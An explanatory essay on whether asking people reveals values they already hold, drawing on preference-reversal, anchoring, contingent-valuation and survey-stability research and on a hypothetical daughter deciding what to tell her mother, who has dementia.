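# Whether asking people can reveal their values

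## What would it mean for values to be private facts that asking uncovers?

Value elicitation is the practice of getting people to state what matters to them, usually so that somebody else can use the answer. Pollsters use questionnaires, doctors ask patients before a serious illness leaves them unable to decide, and economists ask what people would pay to protect a forest. Software engineers elicit values when they collect requirements, and some AI developers do it to decide how a chatbot should behave. The methods differ widely, but much of this work is based on the same assumption, that people already have their values and a well-made question brings them out.

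*Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on "labile" (easily shifted) values, calls it an article of faith among researchers that respondents have fairly well-defined opinions, even if they have never put them into words or numbers. On this view, careful questioning turns those opinions into data, and the procedures are "neutral tools, bias-free channels" that only direct attention to the topic. The rest of the chapter concerns people who do not know what they want, for whom the procedure may shape much of the answer.

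The picture sounds like one claim. It is really five, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others standing.

### Values, preferences, attitudes and norms

A value is something a person treats as worth upholding for its own sake and uses as a standard when judging options. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a politician or a drug. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, whatever any one member thinks of it. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state values or preferences, such as a survey, an interview, a choice task or a group discussion.

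Ordinary cases show that values are distinct from preferences, attitudes and norms. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist behind one of the field's most widely used questionnaires, gives an example in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023). Someone who ranks free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant, but may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Two people can therefore share this preference but hold opposed values. Schwartz also says that values apply more broadly than attitudes and norms. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, while attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Two people who care equally about honesty can have opposite attitudes to the same newspaper because they disagree about whether it lies. And the norm against lying in court applies even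 to a witness who doesn't care about honesty.

The remaining pairs are easier to tell apart. A patient can dislike two drugs and still prefer one of them, so a preference is not an attitude. A norm is different from both, since a dinner guest may prefer to eat with his fingers where the norm requires a fork, and a diner may detest tipping where it is the custom. Elicitation differs in kind from values, preferences, attitudes and norms. It produces an answer, which may or may not reflect a value or preference.

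Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. *Clarifying Values* notes that writers on medical decisions use the word "values" imprecisely, and it adopts a deliberately broad definition that includes worldviews as well as feelings about a treatment's side effects. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* distinguishes more sharply between values, which are high-level and at least minimally stable (truth-seeking, for example), and preferences, which are fluid and which people construct as they learn more. But if values are stable by definition, a wavering answer cannot count against their existence, because a defender can always reclassify it as a preference. In *On the Other Side of Values*, Martin and Lembo describe a split among sociologists between those who treat values as abstract imperatives and those who treat them as patterns of behaviour. Only on the first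 view can a person hold a value without ever acting on it.

### Maria and the three interviewers

Maria's mother has dementia and keeps asking where her husband is. He is dead, and when somebody tells her so, she hears it as if for the first time. Three interviewers ask Maria, in different ways, whether her mother should be told the truth.

When Maria is asked to rate the importance of honesty from 0 to 10, she gives it a nine, which suggests that she thinks her mother should hear the truth. When she is asked for a moment with her mother that she was proud of, she describes an evening when she talked about her father as though he might walk in at any minute. When she is asked what she would say to a sister who lies to their mother, she says she would tell her to stop inventing errands for their father and to steer the talk towards the garden. The first answer favours telling the truth, the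 second a comforting fiction, and the third changing the subject.

The rating looks the most scientific of the three, but it has a known weakness. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey in which about 800 adult family-practice patients rated the importance of living as long as possible and of being comfortable with as little suffering as possible. These goals often compete in end-of-life care, so one would expect people who rate one high to rate the other lower. Both had a median rating of 10 out of 10, and the correlation between them was weak. Maria, who gives honesty a nine, may likewise give kindness a ten. Schwartz's scheme sorts specific values into ten basic ones and puts "honest" under benevolence, next to "helpful" and "forgiving". Her conflict therefore falls within a single basic value, and a benevolence score could not show it.

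Asking people for a proud moment belongs to a tradition of distrusting direct questions. Satterfield (2001) argues in *In Search of Value Literacy* that ethical values fit badly into a question-and-answer format, and recommends narrative tasks for environmental values instead. A story supplies context that a scale leaves out, but it also brings in whatever was unusual about the occasion it describes.

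### Five claims in one picture

The view that values are private facts that asking uncovers combines five claims. A person holds the value before being asked (existence), and it is definite enough for the question to have one correct answer (determinacy). The value belongs to her and does not depend on a conversation or a community (privacy). She can know it and report it correctly (access), and asking her records it without changing it (neutrality).

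Each can fail while the others hold. Determinacy fails, for example, if Maria has cared about honesty all her life, knows that she does, and leaves the interview unchanged, but the value doesn't determine how it applies to a listener who will have forgotten the answer in ten minutes. Her correct report would be "I care about honesty and it doesn't settle this", and a form with ten boxes has no room for that answer.

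A person can have a value and be wrong about what it is. She may sincerely believe that she puts honesty first, although she has upheld kindness in every hard case for thirty years. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), a survey of research on building values into software, lists "values are tacit knowledge" among the factors that make elicitation hard. This assumes that the values exist and are difficult to access. That difficulty may also be temporary. The chatbot interviews in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) started from the observation that people usually offer goals, norms, rules or slogans when someone asks for their values. With guided questions, 97% of participants arrived at a statement of the kind the researchers wanted. This shows that people can reach an articulate answer, but not that they had the answer before they were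 asked.

Suppose Maria firmly and consciously favoured truth until an interviewer asked her to picture her mother's face. Then only neutrality fails, because the question changed her view. Fischhoff and Barnato (2019), in *Value Awareness*, a paper on end-of-life decisions, call this reactive measurement, in which the elicitation may change people by suggesting perspectives to them. Only privacy fails if Maria's value is honouring her parents as her parish understands it. She holds that value, it is definite and she can report it, but the parish settles what counts as honouring, so the content of her value would change if the parish changed its mind.

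Existence is the hardest condition to remove by itself. Suppose Maria receives a questionnaire before her mother's memory fails. She reads it, finds that she has no view and puts it in a drawer. A month later, after the first bad night, she forms a conviction and fills in the form. She had no value when the question came, yet her answer reports a definite value of her own that the question did nothing to produce. The example is contrived because in most interviews the interview itself produces any missing value, so existence and neutrality fail together.

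### Three things "private" can mean

A fact can be private in three senses. The first is that it belongs to one person, as a blood group does, even though laboratory staff know it better than that person. The second is that its owner knows it best. A dreamer knows last night's dream better than anyone else, but someone who heard him shouting can correct him on a detail. The third and strongest sense is that nobody else can know the fact at all, and the usual candidate is exactly what a pain feels like.

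The privacy claim requires only ownership and independence from other people. The access claim comes close to authority but doesn't require it, because Maria could report her value correctly and still know it no better than her sister does. The strongest sense is unnecessary and would undermine the picture. If only Maria could know her value, an interviewer could write down her words but never learn whether they were right, and no later evidence could expose a sincere mistake. L. L. Thurstone, a founder of attitude measurement, kept the senses apart in practice. In *The Measurement of Value* he calls human values "essentially subjective" and says that no physical measurement can represent their intensity, but he treats constructing a subjective scale as a technical problem. He was answering colleagues who believed that social attitudes contain some essence that no measurement can reach, a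 view close to the strongest sense.

### Three views of what an answer is

Three positions recur in the literature, and the five claims separate them.

| Claim | Retrieval view | Construction view | Articulation view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Accepts | Rejects for unfamiliar questions; strong versions reject it for values in general | Accepts, for something not yet in words |
| Determinacy | Accepts | Rejects, before the question | Accepts in part: some wordings are wrong, and more than one may be right |
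| Privacy | Accepts | Divided | Leaves open |
| Access | Accepts | Holds that there is nothing earlier to know, only a result to report | Accepts, after some work |
| Neutrality | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, but distinguishes a faithful change from a distorting one |

The retrieval view is still a working assumption in current research. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* compares ways of eliciting priorities by asking people about ten life values twice within minutes. The experiments use life values because these are assumed to typically take years to change, so a changed answer is evidence against the method. That assumption is reasonable for comparing methods, but experiments that rely on it cannot test it. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a critical review from health economics, objects to the stronger assumption that people have complete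 and context-independent rankings of the alternatives, because constructing such a ranking is an enormous cognitive burden.

On the other side, Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences during elicitation rather than merely reveal them. Part of his evidence is that equivalent methods of asking can produce opposite rankings of options. His claim leaves open that people sometimes just report preferences they already have, and evidence about rankings doesn't by itself show that people construct their values. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), a proposal for gathering software requirements through role-playing games, extends the claim to moral values, which it says "are not stable entities to be elicited as such" but are built in response to conflict and through shared storytelling. Unlike Slovic, it also rejects the idea that values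 are private. But it recommends stories as a way to express tacit knowledge, which must exist before a story can express it. This brings it closer to the articulation view, which the philosopher Charles Taylor made prominent and which holds that putting a value into words partly shapes it but can still get it wrong.

### What could make one of Maria's answers correct?

Perhaps we don't have to choose between her three replies, because they could all be true. The interviewers asked her different questions, about how important honesty is, which act she was proud of and what she would advise. Anyone who wants to use her answers as evidence against stable values must first show that they conflict on the same question, namely what her mother should be told.

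If they do conflict, then on the retrieval view the fact that decides between them is a state Maria was in before the first interviewer arrived. That state would have to rank truth against comfort for a listener who cannot retain the truth, which a general regard for honesty does not do. The deciding fact could instead be her past conduct, which her sister could observe as well as she could, but conduct may show a habit that Maria has never approved of. Or it could be her reflective endorsement, meaning what she would approve of after considering the question with adequate information and time. But she has not yet done that considering, and it may have more than one possible outcome. On the articulation view, an answer is correct if it fits something she already cared about but had not put into words. On a strong construction view, no fact of this kind exists, and one can criticise only the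 procedure, for example for hurrying her or hiding an option.

### Fischhoff's two philosophies

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out the standard framing of the dispute in "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" (*American Psychologist*, 1991). He opened with two real survey questions. One asked people whether, taking everything together, they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The other asked them to recall the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to make that tiredness vanish immediately. People will answer both questions, and Fischhoff wanted to know what researchers must believe about respondents to take such answers at face value.

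The philosophy of articulated values, as he called it, holds that people have a definite answer to any question an investigator asks, provided that they understand it. The investigator's skill therefore lies in wording questions clearly. If two versions of a question produce different answers, the investigator suspects that respondents took them to be about different things. In the terms above, this philosophy accepts existence, determinacy and access for every question, however odd.

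The philosophy of basic values holds that people have firm values on a limited number of matters and work out the rest when they need to. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, restate this view, saying that people construct specific preferences from more basic values and look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. An interviewer's wording is one such cue. People can therefore construct a preference from a value they retrieve, and much of the disagreement between the two views disappears once one specifies whether the claim is about preferences or basic values. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, breaks an evaluation into four steps. Someone specifies the question, and the respondent then understands its terms, articulates a value for that question from her more general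 ones, and expresses that value in a public form. Careful wording helps with understanding and a good response scale helps with expression, but the respondent still has to articulate the value herself.

On positions between the two philosophies, people have stable but partial perspectives that they have never reconciled, and each question brings one of them to mind. Maria may think one way as a daughter and another as a sister. The three interviewers could test this by returning a month later. If she has partial perspectives, each should hear much the same answer as before, and the three answers should still differ. If she was improvising from basic values, her answers to each interviewer should be less steady.

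An investigator who wrongly assumes that a person has articulated values, when she has only basic ones, will treat an improvised answer as a settled conviction. If the person has already made up her mind and the investigator assumes she hasn't, he will press alternative perspectives on her and may talk her out of her view.

Fischhoff listed conditions under which people are likely to have an answer ready. It helps if the issue is familiar and consequential to them, because they have then had time and reason to think about it, and if others discuss it publicly without fighting over it. The consequences should be few, certain, similar enough to compare and already experienced, and the person should not have to answer in two conflicting roles. The question should also come in a familiar form and bear directly on action. Fischhoff and Barnato contrast everyday choices with decisions about dying.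 People learn which foods and detergents they like by trying them repeatedly, but they face a decision about dying only once and have to infer what they want.

Maria meets some of these conditions. The question is familiar and matters a great deal to her. But truth and comfort are hard to compare, she has to answer as both a daughter and a sister, and people disagree sharply about lying to the sick. She gets practice because her mother asks again and again, but her mother cannot later say which reply was kinder. Going by Fischhoff's list, Maria may well have a ready answer to "What do you say when she asks?" but none to "Should your mother be told the truth?" An interviewer who wants the general answer will have to help her work it out, and Fischhoff and Barnato warn that researchers have no accepted standard for telling whether such help has deepened a person's understanding or biased it.

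## Do people have an answer before they are asked?

Maria's interviews are a poor test of whether she had an answer before the first interview, because nobody can say exactly which answer her values require. Psychologists who wanted a sharper test of whether people have answers before they are asked used bets. A bet has known odds and payoffs, and according to the standard theory of rational choice, a person who prefers one bet to another should show that preference however the experimenter asks.

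### One person, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet (P for probability) gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets pay almost the same on average. The P bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the $ bet is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The experimenters first asked people which bet they would rather play. Later they showed people each bet alone, told them to imagine owning a ticket for it, and asked for the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. Many people chose the P bet and then put a higher price on the $ bet.

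Suppose a man chooses the P bet over the $ bet, then prices the P bet at $3.80 and the $ bet at $6. If each price is exactly what the bet is worth to him, he should prefer the $ bet, because $6 is more than $3.80. But he chose the P bet. No single fixed ranking can produce both answers if it is transitive (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C) and he reports it correctly each time. A trader could make money from him by selling him the $ bet for $6, swapping it for the P bet he prefers, and buying that back for $3.80. The man would have lost $2.20 and have neither bet, and the trader could start again.

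Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three versions of the experiment. The percentages below, taken from the proportions they report, are how often people who had chosen one bet put a higher price on the other.

| Experiment | People | Prices and stakes | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 173 | Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| II | 74 | Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
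| III | 14 | Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 73% of the students reversed every time they had chosen a P bet. They said they felt as strongly about those choices as about the ones they later stuck to, so indifference does not explain the reversals. In the third experiment, the experimenter saw each man alone, went through every bet three times, reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them.

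People might still have one true ranking and make slips in reporting it. Let p be the probability that someone truly ranks the P bet higher, r the probability of a slip in choosing and s the probability of a slip in pricing. A reversal from P to $ then has probability p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s), and a reversal from $ to P has probability pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p, they got a value of p(1 − p) above 0.25 in all three experiments. The largest possible value is 0.25, at p = 0.5, where reversals should be equally common in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were reversals from P to $, and 3.1% were reversals from $ to P. Random slips cannot explain that difference, but a systematic error in one of the two tasks could.

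Their explanation is that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03).

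### A casino and two hostile economists

Students playing for small or imaginary sums may have little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running it. Forty-four people completed the game with their own money, including seven who worked as dealers. Players who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time, and the opposite reversal happened 10% of the time.

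The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. When players chose the $ bet over the P bet in these pairs, they offered to pay more to get rid of the $ bet 76% of the time. This helps rule out the possibility that people inflate prices as a bargaining habit or because they would rather play than sell, since both habits would have worked against the effect here. The figure is less reliable than the one for good bets because about a third of the paired prices had opposite signs or included a zero and were left out of the analysis.

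The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", which they report in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They varied the incentives and the procedure, and considered whether students had reacted to the experimenters being psychologists. The preference reversals persisted across these variations, as Collins and James (2015) note. Grether and Plott found more reversals when real money was at stake, although some economists doubt the measure used for that comparison.

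The effect is therefore real, but it is less clear whether people had a preference before they were asked. In the first 1971 experiment, selling prices for P bets averaged 7 cents below what the bets were worth, while those for $ bets averaged $3.56 above. Someone could have preferred the P bet all along and just been bad at pricing long shots. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic took something like this view, writing that the strain of combining different kinds of information may push a person into strategies "that do an injustice to his underlying system of values". This assumes that the values exist before the question is asked. But choices are biased too. In the second experiment, people chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the bigger possible loss and only 34% of the time when it didn't, yet the size of the loss made no difference to their prices. There is therefore no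 obvious reason to trust choices over prices as a report of what people value.

The experimenters also tried to talk people out of their reversals. Of the 11 men they interviewed after the third experiment, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when they saw how a trader could drain their money, and two refused. The six may have been correcting a mistake, or giving in to an interviewer who had been told to become more directive. One man said his assessment of the $ bet had changed because, when he saw it alone, "it wasn't being compared with something".

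### Prices that start from a random number

Preference reversals show people giving two inconsistent answers, and anchoring experiments are meant to show that even a single answer can be arbitrary. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

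People may be unsure of a keyboard's market price and take any number as a hint, so Ariely and colleagues tested something without a market price. They played 132 students an unpleasant high-pitched noise through headphones, then asked one group whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group got no such question. All three groups then said how much they would need to be paid to hear sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40, and nine rounds of pricing and listening did not close the gap. Within each group, everyone wanted more for a longer noise. The researchers call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that people respond sensibly to differences but around an arbitrary base level.

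The paper concludes from the keyboard experiment that the students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" personal values for ordinary products. If they had no such values, that is a failure of existence, and if they had them but couldn't retrieve them, it is a failure of access. The paper's own model suggests a third possibility, a failure of determinacy. In the model, a buyer has a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine, and the anchor determines where in the range she ends up. Her prior view of the wine excludes a price of $100 but isn't definite enough to fix one price.

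Some of the students' judgements did not change. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. After a version of the noise experiment with higher stakes, 90 students ranked 300 seconds of the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their social security numbers had changed their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. Anchors can also shift judgements that don't involve money. In the last experiment, 59 people answered a question that mentioned either one or three minutes of noise, then weighed the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. On average, the one-minute group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162.

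Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with students at UCLA and found a much weaker effect on prices. The original correlations between anchor and price ran from 0.32 to 0.52. Among 79 people stating selling prices, the new correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one of the six was statistically significant. Among 78 people stating buying prices, all six were close to zero. The researchers also tried simple lotteries and found no anchoring. They concede that the difference from the original results may be due to their using a laboratory instead of a classroom and some different products. If so, the original finding is at least fragile.

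Another team, Maniadis, Tufano and List, repeated one of the noise experiments. A summary by the Nottingham School of Economics says they found a smaller effect than the original and that it would be premature to radically revise economic models. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that the team had misread them as a failure to replicate.

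*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than early reports had suggested. For anchoring in general, which includes factual guesses, *50 Years of Anchoring* reports a large effect across 2,603 results, with answers given after high and low anchors differing by about 0.8 standard deviations. But *Anchoring in Economics* found that non-random anchors were associated with larger effects, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* lists random numbers among the conditions in which the effect shrinks or disappears. This weakens in particular the case that people have no answer before they are asked. A random number gives a buyer no information about the product, so only random anchors cleanly separate a person without a price from one who reasonably takes a hint.

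### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Governments sometimes need a money value for things nobody sells, such as clean lakes or rare species. Contingent valuation is the practice of asking people what they would pay for such things. If the answers reflect how much people value something, people should offer to pay more for more of it.

In a study published in 1993 that became the standard counterexample, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Atlanta-area shoppers what their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in open ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

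*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews similar results for many other goods. In one study, drivers would pay only 20% more for a safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In another, people would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. The same researcher then replaced the open question with a yes-or-no question about a stated amount, which some economists had recommended as more natural. With this question, the difference fell to 34%, and people would pay more for one area than for three areas that included it.

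The economist Richard Carson replied in 1997 with a review of the studies that had tested whether payments rise with quantity, and found that in most of them they did. He and other defenders blamed the failures largely on poor surveys. The bird study gave this explanation some support. It told respondents that the birds were much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the population, and someone who cares about whether a species survives may see little difference between those figures. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Exxon had paid for the bird study after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and Carson had led the state of Alaska's survey of the damage from the same spill.

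Carson's reply is sound but limited, because a survey passes this kind of test if payments rise by any statistically detectable amount. A rise of 57% for 57 times as much wilderness would pass in a large enough sample. Nobody can say exactly how much the payment should rise without knowing how quickly people come to value additional wilderness less. But a public body that wants a price per acre will get very different prices depending on the acreage in the question.

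Baron notes that people seem to focus on how important the kind of good is and give little attention to the amount. Their answers became no more sensitive to quantity when experimenters told them that the size of the project was fixed and that their answers would only help decide whether it went ahead. This is evidence against the explanation that people treat the question as a request for a charitable gift. The insensitivity also appears when people only rate a good's importance, which involves no giving, and this counts against the explanation that they are paying for the good feeling of giving. If people who answer $80 mean roughly "birds matter and I would make a sacrifice for them", the near-identical averages are what we would expect if they held that value before the survey but had no rate for converting it into dollars per bird.

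### What Slovic concluded

Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" (1995) draws on more than two decades of such results. Much of its argument concerns violations of invariance, the requirement that preferences stay the same when the options are described, or the question is asked, in an equivalent way. Slovic argued that people facing a difficult decision may start from an anchor, let the most important feature decide, ignore what the options have in common, or restructure the problem until one option looks clearly better. Different tasks encourage different strategies, and the resulting preference depends partly on the strategy.

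One of his examples concerns values more directly than any bet does. Slovic worked with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath on choices between public safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost. As Baron summarises the finding, people chose the programme that saved more lives, but many of them would not pay its extra cost when asked what cost would make the two programmes equally good. Choosing draws attention to the more important feature, while filling in an amount makes people trade one feature against the other. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared views of such cases to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

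The responses to the safety programmes support the third umpire on one point. If people had a fixed rate for exchanging money for lives, both tasks should have revealed it. But people probably already thought lives more important than money, because it is otherwise hard to explain why they favoured the programme that saved more lives when asked to choose.

### Preferences that people discover

Economists can accept the experiments without accepting Slovic's conclusion. Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. He argued that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task, such as a one-off survey about birds, are impulsive and reflect little understanding of it. With incentives and repetition their answers become more stable,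 and with more experience they also take into account how others will behave.

In a study published in 2003, John List found some of the best evidence that experience can remove anomalies in people's choices. At a sports-card show, he gave each person one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, showing the usual reluctance to part with something one owns. Almost half of the professional dealers swapped, and visitors who traded often behaved much more like dealers. Experience does seem to remove this reluctance, though a dealer may swap easily because he sees both objects as stock to resell. If so, we would learn about his trade from his indifference, but little about what he cares for.

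Markets reduce preference reversals too. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether found a lower rate in a 1996 study in which people bid for gambles in auctions. According to Ariely and colleagues, however, the bidders in these auctions adjusted their bids to the market price, so they may have been learning from one another. Ariely and colleagues tested this possibility in one of their noise experiments, in which 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening. Over nine rounds the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents did not converge with groups that had started from a dollar. In the last round each student would have appeared to have discovered a stable price, but that price depended on her group.

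So answers that settle with practice are not enough to show discovery. Plott's hypothesis also predicts that people who start with different answers end up with the same one. This may well be true of ordinary goods that people buy repeatedly, and the weak anchoring effects at UCLA are consistent with it. But Maria's mother cannot give her the kind of feedback that repeated buying provides.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson gave a different reply in his 2008 paper "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?" He accepts that the wording and the set of options shape many choices, but argues that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things they may not yet have met. Someone can be disposed to love a kind of music before anyone has composed it. A researcher who nudges people from one middling option to another learns about the effect of the nudge, because the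 experiment holds fixed most of what makes people like things. Simonson expects dispositions to matter more, and context less, once people experience the thing itself. If he is right, people have preferences before they are asked but often can't report them, since they may not know of a disposition until something triggers it.

### From prices to values

All these experiments concern bets, prices, payments or choices between options, and none shows directly that a person lacks a value. Drawing that conclusion requires assuming that the value, if it existed, would have fixed the answer, which is implausible for most values. Baron gives the example of someone who values the lives of wild animals and has to put a figure on preventing oil spills. She doesn't know how many sea otters a spill kills or how they suffer, so she constructs a number by guessing. Her number could be worthless even though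 she has cared about animals since childhood. Baron concludes that constructed answers do not imply that people have "no relevant values". Similarly, Fischhoff and colleagues say that people who understand what shapes their inferences have a better chance of "learning what they want", which presupposes that there is something to learn.

One must also assume that the instability extends from people's answers to the value behind them. Suppose an interviewer asks Maria whether telling her mother three comforting lies a week would be acceptable, and then asks for her limit. Another interviewer starts from thirty. If her limit depends on the starting number, she had no limit in mind, and a survey that reported one would be reporting the interviewer's number. She might still care about honesty. Showing that she didn't would require evidence that the starting number also affected whether she thought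 lying to her mother needed any excuse at all. The closest test in the anchoring experiments is the ranking of nuisances, and the anchor didn't change the ranking, although annoyance at a noise is very different from a moral standard.

For this defence to work, some choices or payments must be able to count against a value, or the existence claim would be empty. A standard for judging options must at least rule out some answers. Someone who cares about birds should not prefer that more of them die, and someone who puts lives above money should not pick the more expensive programme when it saves fewer people. In the experiments, people mostly got these directions right. They wanted more money for longer noises and would pay more for better wine. But they had no definite amount in mind, and no fixed rate for trading one thing against another. This evidence counts much more against determinacy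 than against existence.

The strongest evidence against people having an answer beforehand would therefore be a case in which the question determines whether they see something as good or bad. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec claim to have found such cases in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. Ariely asked some students whether they would pay to hear him read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. Those asked whether they would pay were later more willing to come for free. If that holds up, people may not know beforehand whether a poetry reading is a pleasure or a chore. But most of the students had probably never thought about hearing their professor recite poetry, and a similar result for something they had cared about for years would be much stronger evidence.

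## Is anything stable beneath the changing answers?

Few people have a settled view on hearing their professor recite poetry, so a question can push them either way. Political surveys ask about matters people have had years to think about, such as taxes and race. A panel survey asks the same people the same questions again months or years later. If people hold their opinions before the interview, most of them should give the same answer the next time, unless something has changed their minds.

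### People who answer as if tossing a coin

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of a panel of American voters. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in interviews two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if people had been gradually changing their minds.

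Converse concluded that the answers came mostly from people with a fixed opinion and people with none, who picked an option more or less at random. He called these random answers "non-attitudes". His model almost perfectly fitted one question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, perhaps because a few people had really changed their minds.

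He also considered whether the questions were simply bad. But people who had brought up a subject such as race without prompting gave much steadier answers to the questions about it, so the same wording worked well enough for people who already cared.

### The same figures with everyone's opinion fixed

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that voters have stable opinions, and that their answers change because vague questions and crude answer categories make those opinions hard to report.

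The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same correlations between interviews. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people; the rest is random error. If everybody has a fixed opinion and the question has a reliability of 0.3, answers from any two interviews will correlate at 0.3, however far apart the interviews are. If instead 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% answer at random, the correlation is also 0.3 at every interval, provided the two groups' answers are equally spread out.

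Three interviews do allow researchers to separate error from real change. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that, if errors are independent and the question is equally reliable each time,

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

stability from first to third interview = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

If all three correlations are 0.3, the reliability is 0.3 and the stability is 1. Converse's odd pattern is therefore what unchanging opinions would produce. But the calculation gives an average for the whole sample, which is the same whether everyone's answers contain some error or some people's answers are entirely error.

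Achen used a related model and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions. Converse's account predicts far more error among some kinds of people than others, but Achen found only a slight difference.

### How averaging brings out a weak signal

In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried to remove the error in people's answers by combining many questions on the same broad subject. Their method treats an opinion as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern in many imperfect answers. Survey methodologists often define attitudes this way. Alwin and Krosnick, for example, define an attitude in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* as an unobserved predisposition to respond favourably or unfavourably to something.

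Averaging helps because the opinion affects every answer in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel out. Take questions that each have a reliability of 0.3, so that 0.3 of the variation comes from the opinion and 0.7 from error. In the average of ten such questions, the opinion still contributes 0.3 but the error shrinks to 0.07. The reliability of the average is 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one question and k is the number of questions:

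reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. With 25 questions, the reliability would rise to 0.91.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors found that opinions on broad subjects such as economic policy looked much more stable when they averaged answers to enough questions. Stability also differed only modestly between well-informed and poorly informed people, with correlations over time about 0.15 apart. This is strong evidence that Converse read too much into single answers, since many people whose answers to one question look random have a recognisable leaning across twenty questions.

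### Is the noise in the question or in the person?

Averaging removes random variation wherever it comes from, so the improvement doesn't show that the questions were at fault. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the variation to the respondents. They describe a teacher who, in May, emphatically wanted the government to spend more because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

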